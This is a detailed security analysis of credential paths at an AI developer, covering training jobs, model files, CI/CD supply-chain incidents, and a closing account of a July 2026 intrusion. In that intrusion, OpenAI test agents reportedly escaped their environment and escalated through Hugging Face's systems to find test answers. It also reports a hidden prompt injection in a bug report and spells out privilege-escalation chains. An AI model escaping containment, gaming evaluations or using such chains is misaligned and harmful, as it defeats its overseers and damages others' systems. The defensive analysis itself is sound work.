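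A clean result means only that the scanner found none of the paths it can detect. The developer can get some idea of what its scanner misses by building the three-hop chain in an empty test account and running the scanner there. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding Labs* offers more than 100 ready-made insecure setups for the same purpose.

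## What researcher-submitted code can do with a training job's credentials

Anyone who can start a job with their own code can act as that job's identity, and researchers at an AI developer use a cluster mostly to start jobs. The scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, starts each job under a service account. The storage service identifies requests only by that account, so all code in the job has the account's rights, whether it comes from the researcher, an imported package, a data loader, or a model file that runs code when the job opens it.

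A researcher who can submit arbitrary code effectively has the permissions of the account that runs their jobs as well as their own. This gives them more access unless they already had all of that account's permissions. If 200 researchers can submit jobs under an account that can read every run folder, all 200 can read the checkpoints, even though the bucket's policy lists only that account as a reader.

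The example developer's policy is much narrower, and a researcher can still get around it. The training job may read only the checkpoint it resumes from, but whoever submits the job chooses that checkpoint. Suppose a researcher has no right to read run 57 but can start new runs and read their results:

1. The researcher submits run 58 and gives run 57's latest checkpoint as the starting point.
2. The scheduler issues the job a 15-minute credential for that checkpoint.
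3. The job loads the weights, trains for zero steps, and hands its state to the checkpoint writer.
4. The writer saves the state in run 58's folder, where the researcher can read it.

No identity exceeds its permissions here, and the code can be an ordinary training script with the number of steps set to zero.

### Where code finds credentials inside a job

A job often has access to more than its own account's credentials. The settings below are for Kubernetes on AWS, but other clouds have similar ones.

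| Place | What code can find there | What closes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Environment variables | Passwords and API keys that an engineer put in the job's definition | Keep secrets out of job definitions; use workload identity or a proxy |
| Mounted token files | Tokens for the Kubernetes API and the cloud | Set `automountServiceAccountToken: false`; mount a cloud token only in the container that needs it |
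| Instance metadata service | Temporary credentials for the node's role | Require version 2 of the service, with a hop limit of 1 |
| The node itself | The kubelet's credentials and other pods' tokens | Forbid privileged pods, host networking and host directories; keep the node's role small |

The metadata service is a local network address where a virtual machine can look up facts about itself and get credentials for its role. It doesn't check which program on the machine sent a request, so a pod that can reach it can act as the node. In version 2 on AWS, a caller first has to request a session token, and the reply can cross only a limited number of network hops. A pod with its own network is one hop farther away than the node, so with a limit of 1 the reply never reaches it. The developer also has to turn off version 1, because it doesn't require a session token.

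The hop limit doesn't stop a pod that uses the node's own network. Podala Narasimha recommends Kubernetes' "restricted" security standard for namespaces that run agents. This standard forbids such pods, privileged pods, and pods that mount the node's directories. A training cluster may need exceptions because some fast network hardware requires extra privileges.

### Model files that run code

Wiz, a cloud security company, tested several of these weaknesses on Hugging Face's service for trying out models (The Hacker News, April 2024). The test used pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions that run when a file is loaded. Hugging Face scanned uploaded pickle files and flagged dangerous ones, but still ran them because many users depended on the format.

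Wiz copied the gpt2 model, added code to it, uploaded it as a private model, and requested a prediction. This gave Wiz a shell in a pod on Amazon's Kubernetes service, where it queried the metadata service and obtained the node's role. Wiz needed the cluster's name to turn that role into a Kubernetes token. Its guesses failed, but the role had default permission to describe virtual machines, and a tag on those machines contained the name. With the node's token, Wiz listed the cluster's pods and read secrets, which it says could have led to other customers' data.

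A permission to describe machines, which looks harmless in a review, completed the attack chain. Wiz recommended the hop limit as the fix and worked with Hugging Face on mitigations. Wiz demonstrated the attack on a real platform, but it sells cloud security products, and Hugging Face has since started using two of them.

Pickle files are also risky within a single developer's systems. If the example developer saves checkpoints as pickle files, an attacker in the training job can put code in one, and that code will run with the evaluation reader's rights when the evaluation job loads the file. Safetensors, the other common format on Hugging Face, stores only the numbers and a description of their layout. Switching to it removes this route from the training job to the evaluation reader, but the developer would have to convert old checkpoints and separately store any training state that isn't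 a plain array.

### Ray clusters open to the internet

In the ShadowRay campaigns, attackers submitted jobs to Ray clusters through Ray's web interface, which on these clusters was open to the internet and had no login.

In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) describe two attack campaigns. Their employer, Oligo Security, reported the first in March 2024, after attackers had compromised thousands of servers. It identified the second in early November 2025, but the attackers may have been active since September 2024. These attackers submitted jobs that used Ray's own scheduling functions to run a program on every machine in a cluster.

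The attackers mostly mined cryptocurrency, but they also took database credentials from jobs' environment variables and configuration files, including root credentials for a production database. Lumelsky and Elbaz found cloud credentials on compromised machines, and one server had a network drive with 240 gigabytes of source code, models and datasets. They say attackers could have stolen the models they found, but this isn't evidence that anyone did.

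Oligo's count of more than 200,000 exposed servers (230,000 elsewhere in the same post) includes decoys that security researchers set up, so it is a poor estimate of how many AI companies are at risk. Oligo also sells software to detect such attacks.

Ray's maintainers dispute that the missing login is a vulnerability, because they designed Ray for trusted networks. They write in the documentation that "security and isolation must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster." A developer who follows this advice should treat all jobs in one Ray cluster as a single identity, and run jobs with different rights in separate clusters. Separate clusters leave more machines idle, because a job can't use spare capacity in a cluster with different rights.

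### The ByteDance intern

A malicious researcher can do damage without an exposed port or a booby-trapped model. Fortune (2024) reported in October that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had confirmed dismissing an intern for allegedly interfering with model training. ByteDance then sued the intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company said the interference affected a research project but no official projects or other business operations.

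Most of the details became public in October 2026, when Tian gave his account in a podcast and former colleagues published theirs. *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), compares the two accounts and reports the status of the lawsuit.

| Claim | Who makes it | Status in mid-October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tian tampered with code to disrupt a team's training jobs in June and July 2024 | ByteDance | The company's own finding |
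| He stopped or froze another intern's jobs about five times in ten days | Tian | Admitted; he denies "poisoning" models |
| He sabotaged two projects over about four months | Former colleagues | Alleged; neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to the new details |
| He breached his contract and owes 500,000 yuan | First-instance court | ByteDance has appealed |
| He owes 8 million yuan in tort damages and a public apology | ByteDance | The first-instance court rejected both claims |

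Bloomberg reviewed a ruling in the case, as 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026) notes, so the award doesn't rest on the parties' word alone.

The colleagues' account describes the method in the most detail. *双面田柯宇* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), retells it and warns that it is one-sided. The colleagues allege that Tian added noise to text data that an image-generation project loaded from shared storage, then rescaled the data so that it would still pass routine checks. They say an engineer later found an altered PyTorch file on a machine that a video-generation project used for training. According to them, the login records showed that only Tian and the people responsible for the machine had logged in.

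If this is accurate, the sabotage required write access to files that other people's jobs would load, but no credential for the weights. Those jobs then did the damage with their own permissions. Podala Narasimha's sample configuration for running untrusted code includes a read-only file system and a container image pinned by its hash, which would both make this harder. Write access to the shared data would also need to be set separately for each project. None of these measures would stop a researcher from sabotaging code they have permission to change.

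In another Beijing case, a criminal court convicted an engineer of destroying AI research data. According to *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), a Hong Kong news report, his company told staff in the summer of 2024 to move their files off an old cluster, after which his department would lose the right to use it. But the company didn't disable his access, and his old password still worked in September. He logged in and used top administrator rights to start deleting another department's files. The command ran for 17 hours and deleted 89 terabytes before anyone stopped it. The court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and he lost his appeal.

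### Checking the submitter's rights

The simplest fix for the run 58 trick is for the scheduler to check, before the job starts, whether the submitter has permission to read the checkpoint the job will resume from. The storage service can't make this check because the requests it receives identify only the job's account, not the submitter.

The choice of account needs a check too. AWS has one in its role-passing permission, but Kubernetes by default lets anyone who can create pods in a namespace run them under any service account there. An administrator can add a check with an admission policy, a rule that the API server applies to each request to create or change something. This line, applied to new jobs, requires the submitter to have a permission called `use` on the account:

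```
authorizer.group('').resource('serviceaccounts')
  .namespace(request.namespace)
  .name(object.spec.template.spec.serviceAccountName)
  .check('use').allowed()
```

The rule has to apply to the job object. Kubernetes' own job controller creates the pods, so a rule on pods alone would check the controller's rights instead of the researcher's. Every other kind of object that can start pods needs an equivalent rule. If researchers submit jobs through an internal website that uses its own account, the API server can identify only the website, so the website has to check each researcher's rights.

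A strict rule that a job's rights *J* must be a subset of the researcher's rights *U* blocks legitimate jobs that need rights the researcher lacks. For example, a researcher may need to test a restricted model that they aren't allowed to download. The developer then needs an approved evaluation program with fixed commands, which researchers can't change. The rule also complicates restarts. If the scheduler checks the owner's rights again at each restart, a run can fail overnight because its owner changed teams. If it doesn't, the run keeps rights that its owner has lost.

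### Running user code without credentials

A stronger design keeps the credentials from the researcher's code. A small trusted process downloads the starting checkpoint before training begins. The training code then writes each new checkpoint to a local directory, and the trusted process uploads it using the create-only right from the example developer's policy. The training code and the trusted process can run as separate containers in one pod, with the token mounted only in the trusted container. The containers still share a network, so access to the metadata service must be blocked for both.

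The trusted process must treat everything it receives as hostile. If it loads a pickle file to check it, any code in the file runs with the upload credential. If it follows symbolic links (files that point to other files), the training code can leave a link named `checkpoint` that points to the token. The trusted process would then upload its own token to a folder that the researcher can read. It should copy files as raw bytes, refuse links, and choose the destination itself.

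The extra local copy adds little time to a large run. If 1,000 machines each save 2 gigabytes of a 2-terabyte checkpoint to a disk that writes 2 gigabytes a second, the copy takes one second, and the upload can continue in the background. Changing the training code takes more work, because many programs read and write cloud storage directly. Researchers also can no longer open a shell in a running job and fetch an older checkpoint for comparison, which is a convenient way to debug.

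### Adding credentials outside the job

Training data may be too large to download in advance. The job can instead request it through a credential-injecting proxy, which adds the key outside the job. Tailscale says its proxy also logs every attempt to use a credential.

A proxy prevents theft of the key but doesn't by itself prevent its misuse, since malicious code in the job can send requests through the proxy too. The proxy therefore has to identify the job and check which file each request is for and whether it is a read or a write. If the data also passes through the proxy, 1,000 machines each reading at 1 gigabit a second would need the capacity of a hundred 10-gigabit links. To avoid carrying that traffic, the proxy can return a signed link that lets the job download one file directly and expires after a few minutes. Anyone who obtains the link can use it until then, but only for that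 file.

The main drawback for researchers is compatibility, because cloud libraries normally look for credentials and sign requests themselves. Tailscale wrote in July 2026 that most of its customers hadn't yet looked at its proxy.

### Isolated sandboxes

Ordinary containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let code in one container take over the machine. Podala Narasimha recommends two stronger sandboxes for untrusted code. gVisor puts a second kernel between the program and the machine's own, and Kata Containers runs each pod in a small virtual machine. gVisor slows programs that make many requests to the operating system, which could include a data loader that opens millions of small files. New sandboxes also take time to start unless the developer keeps some ready.

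A sandbox protects the node, but code running inside it can steal a token mounted there as easily as it could without the sandbox. Stronger kernel isolation alone would not have stopped Wiz's request to the metadata service either, because that request was ordinary network traffic.

Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM Research tested two proprietary products in 2025 and found similar gaps in one of them, a platform for building AI agents (*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, 2026). Users could run any Python code in a container with unrestricted outbound network access and environment variables that referred to internal services. Files also persisted between sessions, so one user could come across another's data. The developer should delete a sandbox and its storage after each job, though researchers will then have to reinstall their packages or build them into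 an image.

### When the submitter is an AI agent

An AI agent that runs experiments can submit jobs through the same scheduler and inherit the same rights, but what it submits may depend on text written by strangers. The other product that Eykholt and colleagues tested was an assistant that fixes reported software bugs. An attacker could put instructions in a bug report that were invisible on the displayed page, and the assistant followed them when the repository's owner tagged the report for it. The assistant could run only certain commands, but two of these, `sed` and `find`, can start other programs. An attacker could use them to open a shell in a container that had access to cloud storage with copies of other repositories.

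The assistant's developers had argued that a user who tags a report consents to whatever the agent does. The test, run in an isolated copy of the system, showed that this consent is a weak safeguard because the owner couldn't see the instructions. Two products are too few to estimate how common such flaws are.

Having a person approve each job also scales badly. If agents submit 500 jobs a day and each review takes three minutes, the reviews take 25 hours of work a day. The developer can reserve human review for jobs that access model weights, and use policy to limit what the other jobs can access.

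Limits on agents work better if each agent has its own identity. When all agents share one service account, the account must have every right that any of them needs, and disabling it stops all of them. With separate identities, the developer can give an agent rights for one task, cap how many jobs it submits, and disable it without stopping the others.

Giving an agent a separate identity doesn't stop a researcher from using it to reach data they can't read themselves. To prevent this, Podala Narasimha proposes exchanging the user's token for a narrower one that names both the user and the agent. The service receiving it allows only actions that both are permitted to take. He presents this as a design and reports no measurements of how well it works.

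For a training run, the scheduler has to apply this limit to the job by issuing it credentials limited to *U* ∩ *A*. If the scheduler checks the combined token but then starts the job under a shared training account, the agent's code gets all of *J* again. The scheduler also has to keep renewing the job's credentials for weeks, long after the original token has expired. That makes it a token broker with access to every run, so the developer should keep researchers' and agents' code off the scheduler's machines.

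## Incidents in which build and release systems were the way in

A CI/CD system runs code from nearly every team, along with third-party packages, while a training job mostly runs one team's code. It needs to read all the source code to build it, and it often holds the credentials for deploying the result. Production machines then run that result with their own permissions, and few engineers examine a finished image before it is deployed.

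The best evidence on how attackers exploit build and release systems comes from post-mortems, the accounts that organizations publish after an incident. They record real consequences, sometimes minute by minute, but only for attacks that somebody noticed and chose to disclose, so quieter thefts are probably missing. In many of the cases below, outsiders raised the alarm. A customer alerted CircleCI, security researchers reported the tj-actions and TanStack attacks, and Grafana Labs heard from its extortionists. None of these accounts reports stolen model weights.

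### From a commit to a container that loads weights

Suppose an engineer at the example developer changes the serving program:

1. The engineer submits the change, a colleague approves it, and it joins the main branch of the code.
2. The CI system starts a workflow, a scripted series of steps, on a build machine called a runner. The runner downloads the source code, outside packages, and any ready-made steps that the workflow uses. On GitHub Actions, the CI system of the code-hosting site GitHub, these ready-made steps are called actions.
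3. The runner compiles and tests the program, which means running code from all of those sources.
4. The workflow packs the program into an image and uploads it to the registry under the CI builder's identity.
5. A deployment tool switches the cluster to the new image. Each replica downloads it, starts it under the serving fleet's identity, and loads the released weights.

The storage service receives a request only in step 5, and that request comes from the serving fleet, as expected. An attacker who gets code into step 2 or 3 never has to request a checkpoint using the CI builder's identity. In many pipelines, the credentials for step 4 are already on the runner during step 3.

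### SolarWinds and CircleCI

SolarWinds sells Orion, a network management program that many large companies and US agencies used. According to Krebs on Security (2021), attackers first entered its development environment on September 4, 2019. *SUNSPOT*, a report by the security company CrowdStrike, analyzes the implant that the attackers later installed on the machines that compiled Orion. According to SecurityWeek, the implant checked every second for a running build and, if the build was Orion, replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor. SolarWinds' normal release process then delivered the backdoor as a genuine update.

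As many as 18,000 customers received the backdoored SolarWinds product, according to Vumetric's *'Sunspot' Malware Used to Insert Backdoor Into SolarWinds Product* (2021), though the attackers sent further tools to only a few hundred. The public learned of the attack in December 2020, fifteen months after the attackers first got in. The attackers had removed their implant from the build environment six months before anyone discovered it (Vumetric, 2021). They exploited the build machine's place in the release process, which does not expire.

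CircleCI runs a CI system for other companies, so it stored their deployment secrets. According to CircleCI's incident report, malware infected an engineer's laptop on December 16, 2022, and stole a login session that had already passed two-factor authentication. The engineer's job included creating access tokens for production systems. On December 22, the attackers copied customers' environment variables, tokens and keys. CircleCI had encrypted this data, but the attackers took the encryption keys from a running process.

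A customer noticed suspicious activity on December 29, and CircleCI warned all its customers on January 4, 13 days after the theft. Long-lived secrets would have worked until their owners replaced them, and replacing them was slow. The UK's Ministry of Justice used CircleCI to deploy to its cloud platform, and its *Incident on 2023-01-05* (2023) records a repair time of 673 hours, or four weeks. When CircleCI published its account, fewer than five customers had reported break-ins, but the company said it had no way to know whether the thieves had used keys to other companies' systems.

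### One stolen token leads to the next

In March 2025, attackers altered `tj-actions/changed-files`, an action that lists which files a commit changed. More than 23,000 repositories used it, according to an alert from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's financial center. The attackers moved the labels of nearly every published version, v1 through v45.0.7, to a single malicious commit, according to Tenable's *CVE-2025-30066*. Workflows set to use an older version therefore ran the malicious code, which copied secrets from the runner's memory into the build log. Anyone can read that log if the repository is public.

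*Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists cloud access keys, GitHub tokens, private RSA keys and tokens for npm, the main JavaScript package registry, among the secrets at risk. Some of these expire when the job ends, while others last until someone revokes them. The security company StepSecurity spotted the tampering on March 14, the day it began. SecurityWeek reported at the time that there was no evidence that anyone had collected the leaked secrets.

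It took until April 2 to work out how the attackers got in. They started with one token from a workflow of SpotBugs, a tool for finding programming errors, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Tj-actions Supply Chain Attack Traced Back to Single GitHub Token Compromise*. From there they reached reviewdog, a set of code review tools. A tj-actions workflow ran a reviewdog action through another action, and Unit 42 explains that this exposed the token of the bot that maintained tj-actions. The first targets were projects connected to Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange.

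A year later, a similar chain of compromises reached LiteLLM, a Python library that lets a program call many companies' language models through one interface. LiteLLM's CI system ran Trivy, an open-source security scanner. Attackers who had compromised Trivy used it to obtain the credentials for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI, the Python package registry. Trivy only needed to read code, but it ran where it could also get the publishing credentials.

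On March 24, 2026, the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM. Trend Micro reports that these versions searched for more than 50 categories of secrets and carried a toolkit for spreading through Kubernetes clusters. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's founders Dholakia and Jaff, says they were available for about 40 minutes, while Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* says about three hours. At the 3.4 million downloads a day that Snyk cites, that would be about 94,000 or 425,000 downloads, respectively. Both figures are upper limits, since many downloads request an older version. METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* notes that LiteLLM's official Docker image was unaffected because it specifies exact package versions.

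In late 2025, a worm known as Shai-Hulud automated this chain. It appeared on npm in September and returned in November. It stole npm tokens from machines that installed an infected package, then published infected versions of the other packages those tokens could publish. The tokens were often long-lived and covered all of a maintainer's packages. Google Cloud cites the large campaigns of 2025 and early 2026 as a reason for organizations to plan specifically for attacks on open-source packages.

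### Trusting a repository instead of a secret

After its incident, CircleCI advised customers to use OIDC tokens wherever possible. OpenID Connect (OIDC) is a standard for signed identity tokens. A job on a build system can exchange one for short-lived credentials, as the evaluation reader did earlier. Package registries also accept these tokens, which is called trusted publishing. Trail of Bits' *Trusted publishing* (2023) describes the exchange on PyPI. npm added support for CircleCI in April 2026, and Optimism, a blockchain project, switched soon afterwards. Optimism says the resulting token lasts minutes and can publish only one package.

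For a workflow on GitHub, the subject claim normally contains the repository and the branch. The example developer's rule for uploading serving images to a registry on AWS could contain this condition:

```json
"StringEquals": {
  "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:aud": "sts.amazonaws.com",
  "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:sub":
    "repo:example-lab/serving:ref:refs/heads/main"
}
```

Engineers often loosen the second value with a wildcard, which also requires changing `StringEquals` to `StringLike`.

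| Subject in the rule | Who can take on the role |
| --- | --- |
| `repo:example-lab/serving:ref:refs/heads/main` | Workflows on the main branch of one repository |
| `repo:example-lab/serving:*` | Workflows on any branch, including code nobody has reviewed |
| `repo:example-lab/*` | Workflows in any repository of the organization |
| `repo:example-lab*` | The same, plus any outsider who registers an organization called, say, `example-lab-tools` |

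The third row shows the common error. It lets teams create repositories without anyone editing the rule, but a researcher who can create a repository can then write a workflow that uploads serving images. trackr.live's *OIDC trust policies are the CI/CD attack surface nobody is watching* describes how federation moves the trust decision from a secret store into a condition that almost nobody reviews once someone has copied it into forty other roles.

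Even the first row does not restrict which code the workflow runs. Everything that a job on the main branch loads is trusted, including any files from somewhere else.

### Code from strangers

Open-source projects test code contributed by people they don't know. In 2023, the security researchers Adnan Khan and John Stawinski showed that this put PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, at serious risk. They first got a trivial correction accepted, because GitHub's default setting required manual approval only for first-time contributors. Their next contribution then ran on one of PyTorch's build machines without approval. The machine was reused between jobs, so their code could stay there until a later job ran with better credentials. They obtained tokens and cloud keys that would have let them alter PyTorch releases, but reported the problem instead.

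In December 2024, attackers used the build system of Ultralytics, which makes popular image-recognition models, to release malicious code. They hid commands in the name of a branch, and an automated workflow executed them. They then used the build cache, which stores downloaded packages to speed up later builds, to insert a cryptocurrency miner into two official releases. Within days, they published two more malicious releases using an old PyPI token that nobody had revoked.

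TanStack suffered the most instructive attack of this type on May 11, 2026. It publishes JavaScript libraries, one of which gets over 12.7 million downloads a week, according to Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* (2026). TanStack's own post-mortem, available in traeai's *Postmortem*, gives the steps in unusual detail:

1. The attacker proposed a change from a copy of the repository. One workflow measured the size of each proposed change by building it, with a trigger called `pull_request_target` that doesn't wait for approval.
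2. The attacker's code planted files in a 1.1-gigabyte package cache, under the name that the release workflow would look up. The workflow's author had given this job read-only permissions, but cache writes use a separate token that the setting doesn't cover. Two minutes later, the attacker emptied the proposal and closed it.
3. Almost eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix. The release workflow started on the main branch, restored the cache, and ran the planted files.
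4. The malware read the runner's memory, extracted an OIDC token, and published to npm directly. Tests had failed, so the workflow's own publishing step never ran.

The attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in about six minutes. The token was short-lived and came from the correct repository, workflow and branch, so npm accepted it. An outside researcher reported the attack about half an hour after it began. But npm doesn't let maintainers remove a package that others depend on, so people could keep installing most of the malicious versions until npm's staff took them down.

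The packages also had valid provenance, a signed statement of which source code, workflow and build service produced a file. SLSA (2026), the project behind the main standard for such statements, says plainly that they did not protect users here. The statements accurately described the workflow that published the packages, but the malware was running inside that workflow. Provenance would be more useful against the LiteLLM attack, where the published package contained code that was not in the repository, but only if LiteLLM issued provenance and the people installing the package required it.

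TanStack concluded that trusted publishing lacks a review of each release. Adventures in Nodeland, a newsletter about JavaScript, argues that a second maintainer should have to approve every release of the most popular packages. Such a rule would probably have stopped this attack if npm had enforced it, but many packages have only one maintainer.

### What reached AI companies

On March 31, 2026, attackers used a maintainer's hijacked npm account to publish poisoned versions of Axios, a library for sending web requests. Google attributes the attack to a North Korean group, The Hacker News (2026) reports. OpenAI's workflow for signing its Mac applications installed one of the poisoned versions, and it had access to the signing certificate. Anyone with that certificate could make a malicious program look like ChatGPT's desktop app.

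In *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), OpenAI judged that the malware probably did not get the certificate, partly because the workflow loaded it at a different time from when the malware ran. OpenAI replaced the certificate anyway and gave users until May 8 to update. It traced the problem to a movable version label on an action and the lack of a minimum age for new packages.

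OpenAI then began introducing such controls more quickly, but hadn't finished when the TanStack malware arrived six weeks later. The malware infected two employees' devices that didn't yet have the new controls. From there it took what *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (OpenAI, 2026) calls limited credential material from source code repositories. Those repositories contained signing certificates, so OpenAI replaced its certificates a second time. OpenAI reported that its investigation, which included an outside forensics firm, found no sign that the attackers had reached production systems or intellectual property.

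The attackers next infected packages from companies including Mistral AI, the French model developer. According to the blog saltdata's summary of Mistral's advisory, one version of the `mistralai` package on PyPI ran malicious code as soon as a program imported it. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* reports that the wider campaign infected more than 170 packages that day.

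An evaluation job that installed one of these packages would have been valuable to the attackers. The TanStack malware looked for Kubernetes service-account tokens and queried the cloud metadata services, which is where a job's credentials tend to be.

The most complete account from a downstream victim comes from Grafana Labs, a maker of monitoring software. The malware was running on Grafana Labs' build machines at 19:21, about a minute after the first malicious release. The company replaced the credentials it believed the malware had taken, but missed one. On May 14, an attacker used that credential, which belonged to a delivery bot, to copy all of the company's repositories. The company learned of the theft from a ransom demand on May 16, four and a half days after the credential leaked, and refused to pay.

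Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) says the company audited 280 GitHub applications afterwards, removing several and reducing the permissions of others. The company also introduced a token broker for its GitHub credentials. Attackers used a stolen GitHub App token in the July 2026 intrusions as well.

### A build system for the example developer

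The example developer can split its CI builder into separate identities, so that code from strangers never runs next to a credential worth stealing.

| Identity | Rights | Code it may run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test | Read source code and packages; no secrets; no writes to a shared cache | Anything, including contributions nobody has reviewed |
| Build | Add new images to the registry | Reviewed code on the main branch, and packages pinned to a hash |
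| Release | Approve one image for production | Only its own short program |

The CI system runs each job on a fresh machine and deletes the machine afterwards. The build service signs the provenance statement outside the machine where packages run, since malware could otherwise request a signature. Before approving an image, the release identity checks that statement and waits for a second engineer to confirm. The cluster starts only approved images, which it identifies by hash. No build or release identity can read weights, so the separate identity described earlier still copies new models into the released folder.

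The judgments below about how much this design would have helped in the incidents above are inferences from the published accounts, and nobody has tested them.

| Incident | Would have helped | Would not have helped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SolarWinds | Fresh build machines, unless the attackers altered the template for them too | Signed provenance, which could have listed the right source code even though the build used an altered file |
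| CircleCI | Federation, which leaves no stored secret to copy | Fresh build machines, because the thieves took secrets from CircleCI's databases |
| PyTorch | Fresh build machines; no secrets for outside contributions | Pinned packages |
| Ultralytics | A separate cache for untrusted code; deleting old tokens | Provenance on the first two releases, which came from the real workflow |
| tj-actions | Pinning the action to a hash; no secrets in jobs that only inspect code | A minimum age for new versions, because the attackers changed old ones |
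| Late-2025 npm worm | Federation in place of publishing tokens; a minimum package age | Fresh build machines, because a copied token works elsewhere |
| LiteLLM | A separate release identity that the scanner couldn't reach | Reviewing the source code, which was clean |
| Axios at OpenAI | Pinned packages; signing in a job that installs nothing | Fresh build machines, because the malware arrived with the build |
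| TanStack | A separate cache for untrusted code; a second person's approval | A branch condition, short-lived tokens or provenance |
| OpenAI's employee devices | A minimum package age; certificates kept outside repositories | Any control that applies only to build machines |
| Grafana Labs | A minimum package age; a delivery bot restricted to the few repositories it needs | Fresh build machines, because the attacker used the credential elsewhere |

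A separate release identity would have kept TanStack's publishing token away from the malware, and because the tests failed, the release job wouldn't have run. TanStack acknowledges that it was lucky, because a more careful attacker could have left the tests working. The poisoned cache could then have produced a working but malicious package, which the release job would have published with the proper token. Release builds should therefore skip the shared cache. Downloading TanStack's 1.1 gigabytes again takes about nine seconds on a one-gigabit link, or longer from a registry with many small files.

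Requiring packages to reach a minimum age before installation takes little effort and would have blocked several of these attacks, because the malicious versions of LiteLLM and TanStack's packages were discovered within hours. It works only if somebody else finds the malware first. Security companies scan new releases, so that is reasonably likely for popular packages but much less likely for little-used libraries. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so engineers need a way to make exceptions. Pinning doesn't give full protection either, because an action pinned to a hash can still call another action by a movable label, as happened with reviewdog.

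None of these measures removes the path from the build system to the weights. An approved image runs with the serving fleet's permissions, and two engineers can approve a malicious package update that neither has read. The developer can reduce the damage by starting each new image on a few replicas whose only route to the internet is through the service that returns answers to users, and by checking whether the image tries to connect anywhere else.

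## The July 2026 intrusions at Hugging Face and OpenAI, credential by credential

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. Some of the agents running on those models left the test environment and, between July 11 and 13, broke into Hugging Face's production systems to look for the test answers. They escaped through unknown flaws in a package server at OpenAI and entered Hugging Face's systems through weaknesses in its dataset processing. After that, they advanced mainly by using valid credentials that belonged to other programs.

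Hugging Face published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) on July 27, and OpenAI published its technical report in August. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took over four and a half days. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of them took place on July 11, the day the agents expanded their access from a single worker to administrator rights.

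The table lists the credentials roughly in the order the agents used them. It draws on the two companies' accounts of the intrusions, partly as quoted or summarized by other writers. The third column is inferred from what each program does.

| Credential | Right it held | Right its job needed | Next step it allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secrets in the dataset worker's environment | Access to an internal database, a storage bucket and private datasets | Read the dataset it is processing | Reading private data |
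| Temporary credentials of the node | List networks, clusters and registries; act as the node in Kubernetes | Join the cluster and run the node's own pods | A map of the cloud account; a route to other programs on the node |
| Storage driver's token | Create pods anywhere in the cluster | Attach storage to pods | Root access on eleven nodes |
| One Kubernetes Secret | 136 production keys | For each program, the few keys it uses | The VPN key, among others |
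| VPN key for build machines | Enroll machines repeatedly | Enroll one build machine for one job | 181 enrolled nodes and a way to the private code |
| Connector credential | Administrator rights, shared across clusters | The connector's own tasks in one cluster | Administrator on two clusters within a second |
| Token-signing key | Sign a token for a user's account | Sign tokens for users who have logged in | Download of a user's private file |
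| GitHub App token | Change private code and open pull requests | The app's own task in its own repositories | Running code in the build system |

### From one worker to eleven nodes

The agents started with 14 Hugging Face user tokens that somebody had left in a public dataset. OpenAI reports that one agent confirmed the accounts could write to the platform and then shared the tokens with the others. On July 11, an agent published a specially built dataset. When a Hugging Face worker opened it, the worker returned its environment variables, which included production credentials.

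Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), from July 16, described two ways of running code on a worker, but the later timeline clarified that one of them only disclosed files, as the security monitoring vendor Elastic points out. The agents therefore held production secrets before they had run any commands at Hugging Face. A worker with no stored secrets in its environment would have exposed much less at that point. One of the secrets was a static credential for an internal database, which the agents opened that evening, according to Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), a second-hand summary with clock times.

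Once the agents could run code, they collected the node's temporary credentials from the metadata service. Wiz had done the same on another Hugging Face service in 2024. At 17:33 UTC, the agents used temporary cloud credentials from outside addresses to list the company's networks, clusters and registries. A network condition on the role, like those in the example developer's policy, would have blocked these calls.

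The storage driver, which attaches storage to pods, gave the agents far more access. According to trackr.live, they used TokenRequest to obtain 24-hour tokens for the driver's service accounts. They then queried the API server for those accounts' permissions, which included creating pods across the whole cluster. That permission is nearly equivalent to administrator access, because anyone who has it can use every service account in the cluster. The agents created a privileged pod with the node's file system mounted, became root on the node, and repeated this until they controlled eleven nodes. The pods restarted themselves, so deleting them would not have stopped the attack.

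According to *Every credential was a read*, a post by the identity vendor Delinea, Hugging Face named two mistakes of its own here, the driver's overly broad role and a missing admission policy. Fixing either would probably have blocked this step. Attaching storage does not normally require creating pods, and a driver that starts helper pods needs that right in only one namespace. An admission policy could have refused the privileged pod no matter which account requested it. But the policy would have needed an exception for the storage driver's own pods, which often run with extra privileges, and a carelessly written exception would have let the agents' pod through too.

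### Keys that worked in too many places

At 20:23 UTC the agents read the Secret with 136 production keys. Kubernetes grants read access to a whole Secret, so a program that reads it to get one key also gets the other 135. Splitting the Secret into smaller ones would limit the damage if an attacker took over such a program. It would have done little here, because the agents could already create pods throughout the cluster and mount other Secrets in them. Tailscale, which sells a credential-injecting proxy, says the proxy would have prevented the agents from reading those keys if it had been fully deployed. This is plausible for any key a proxy can add to a request.

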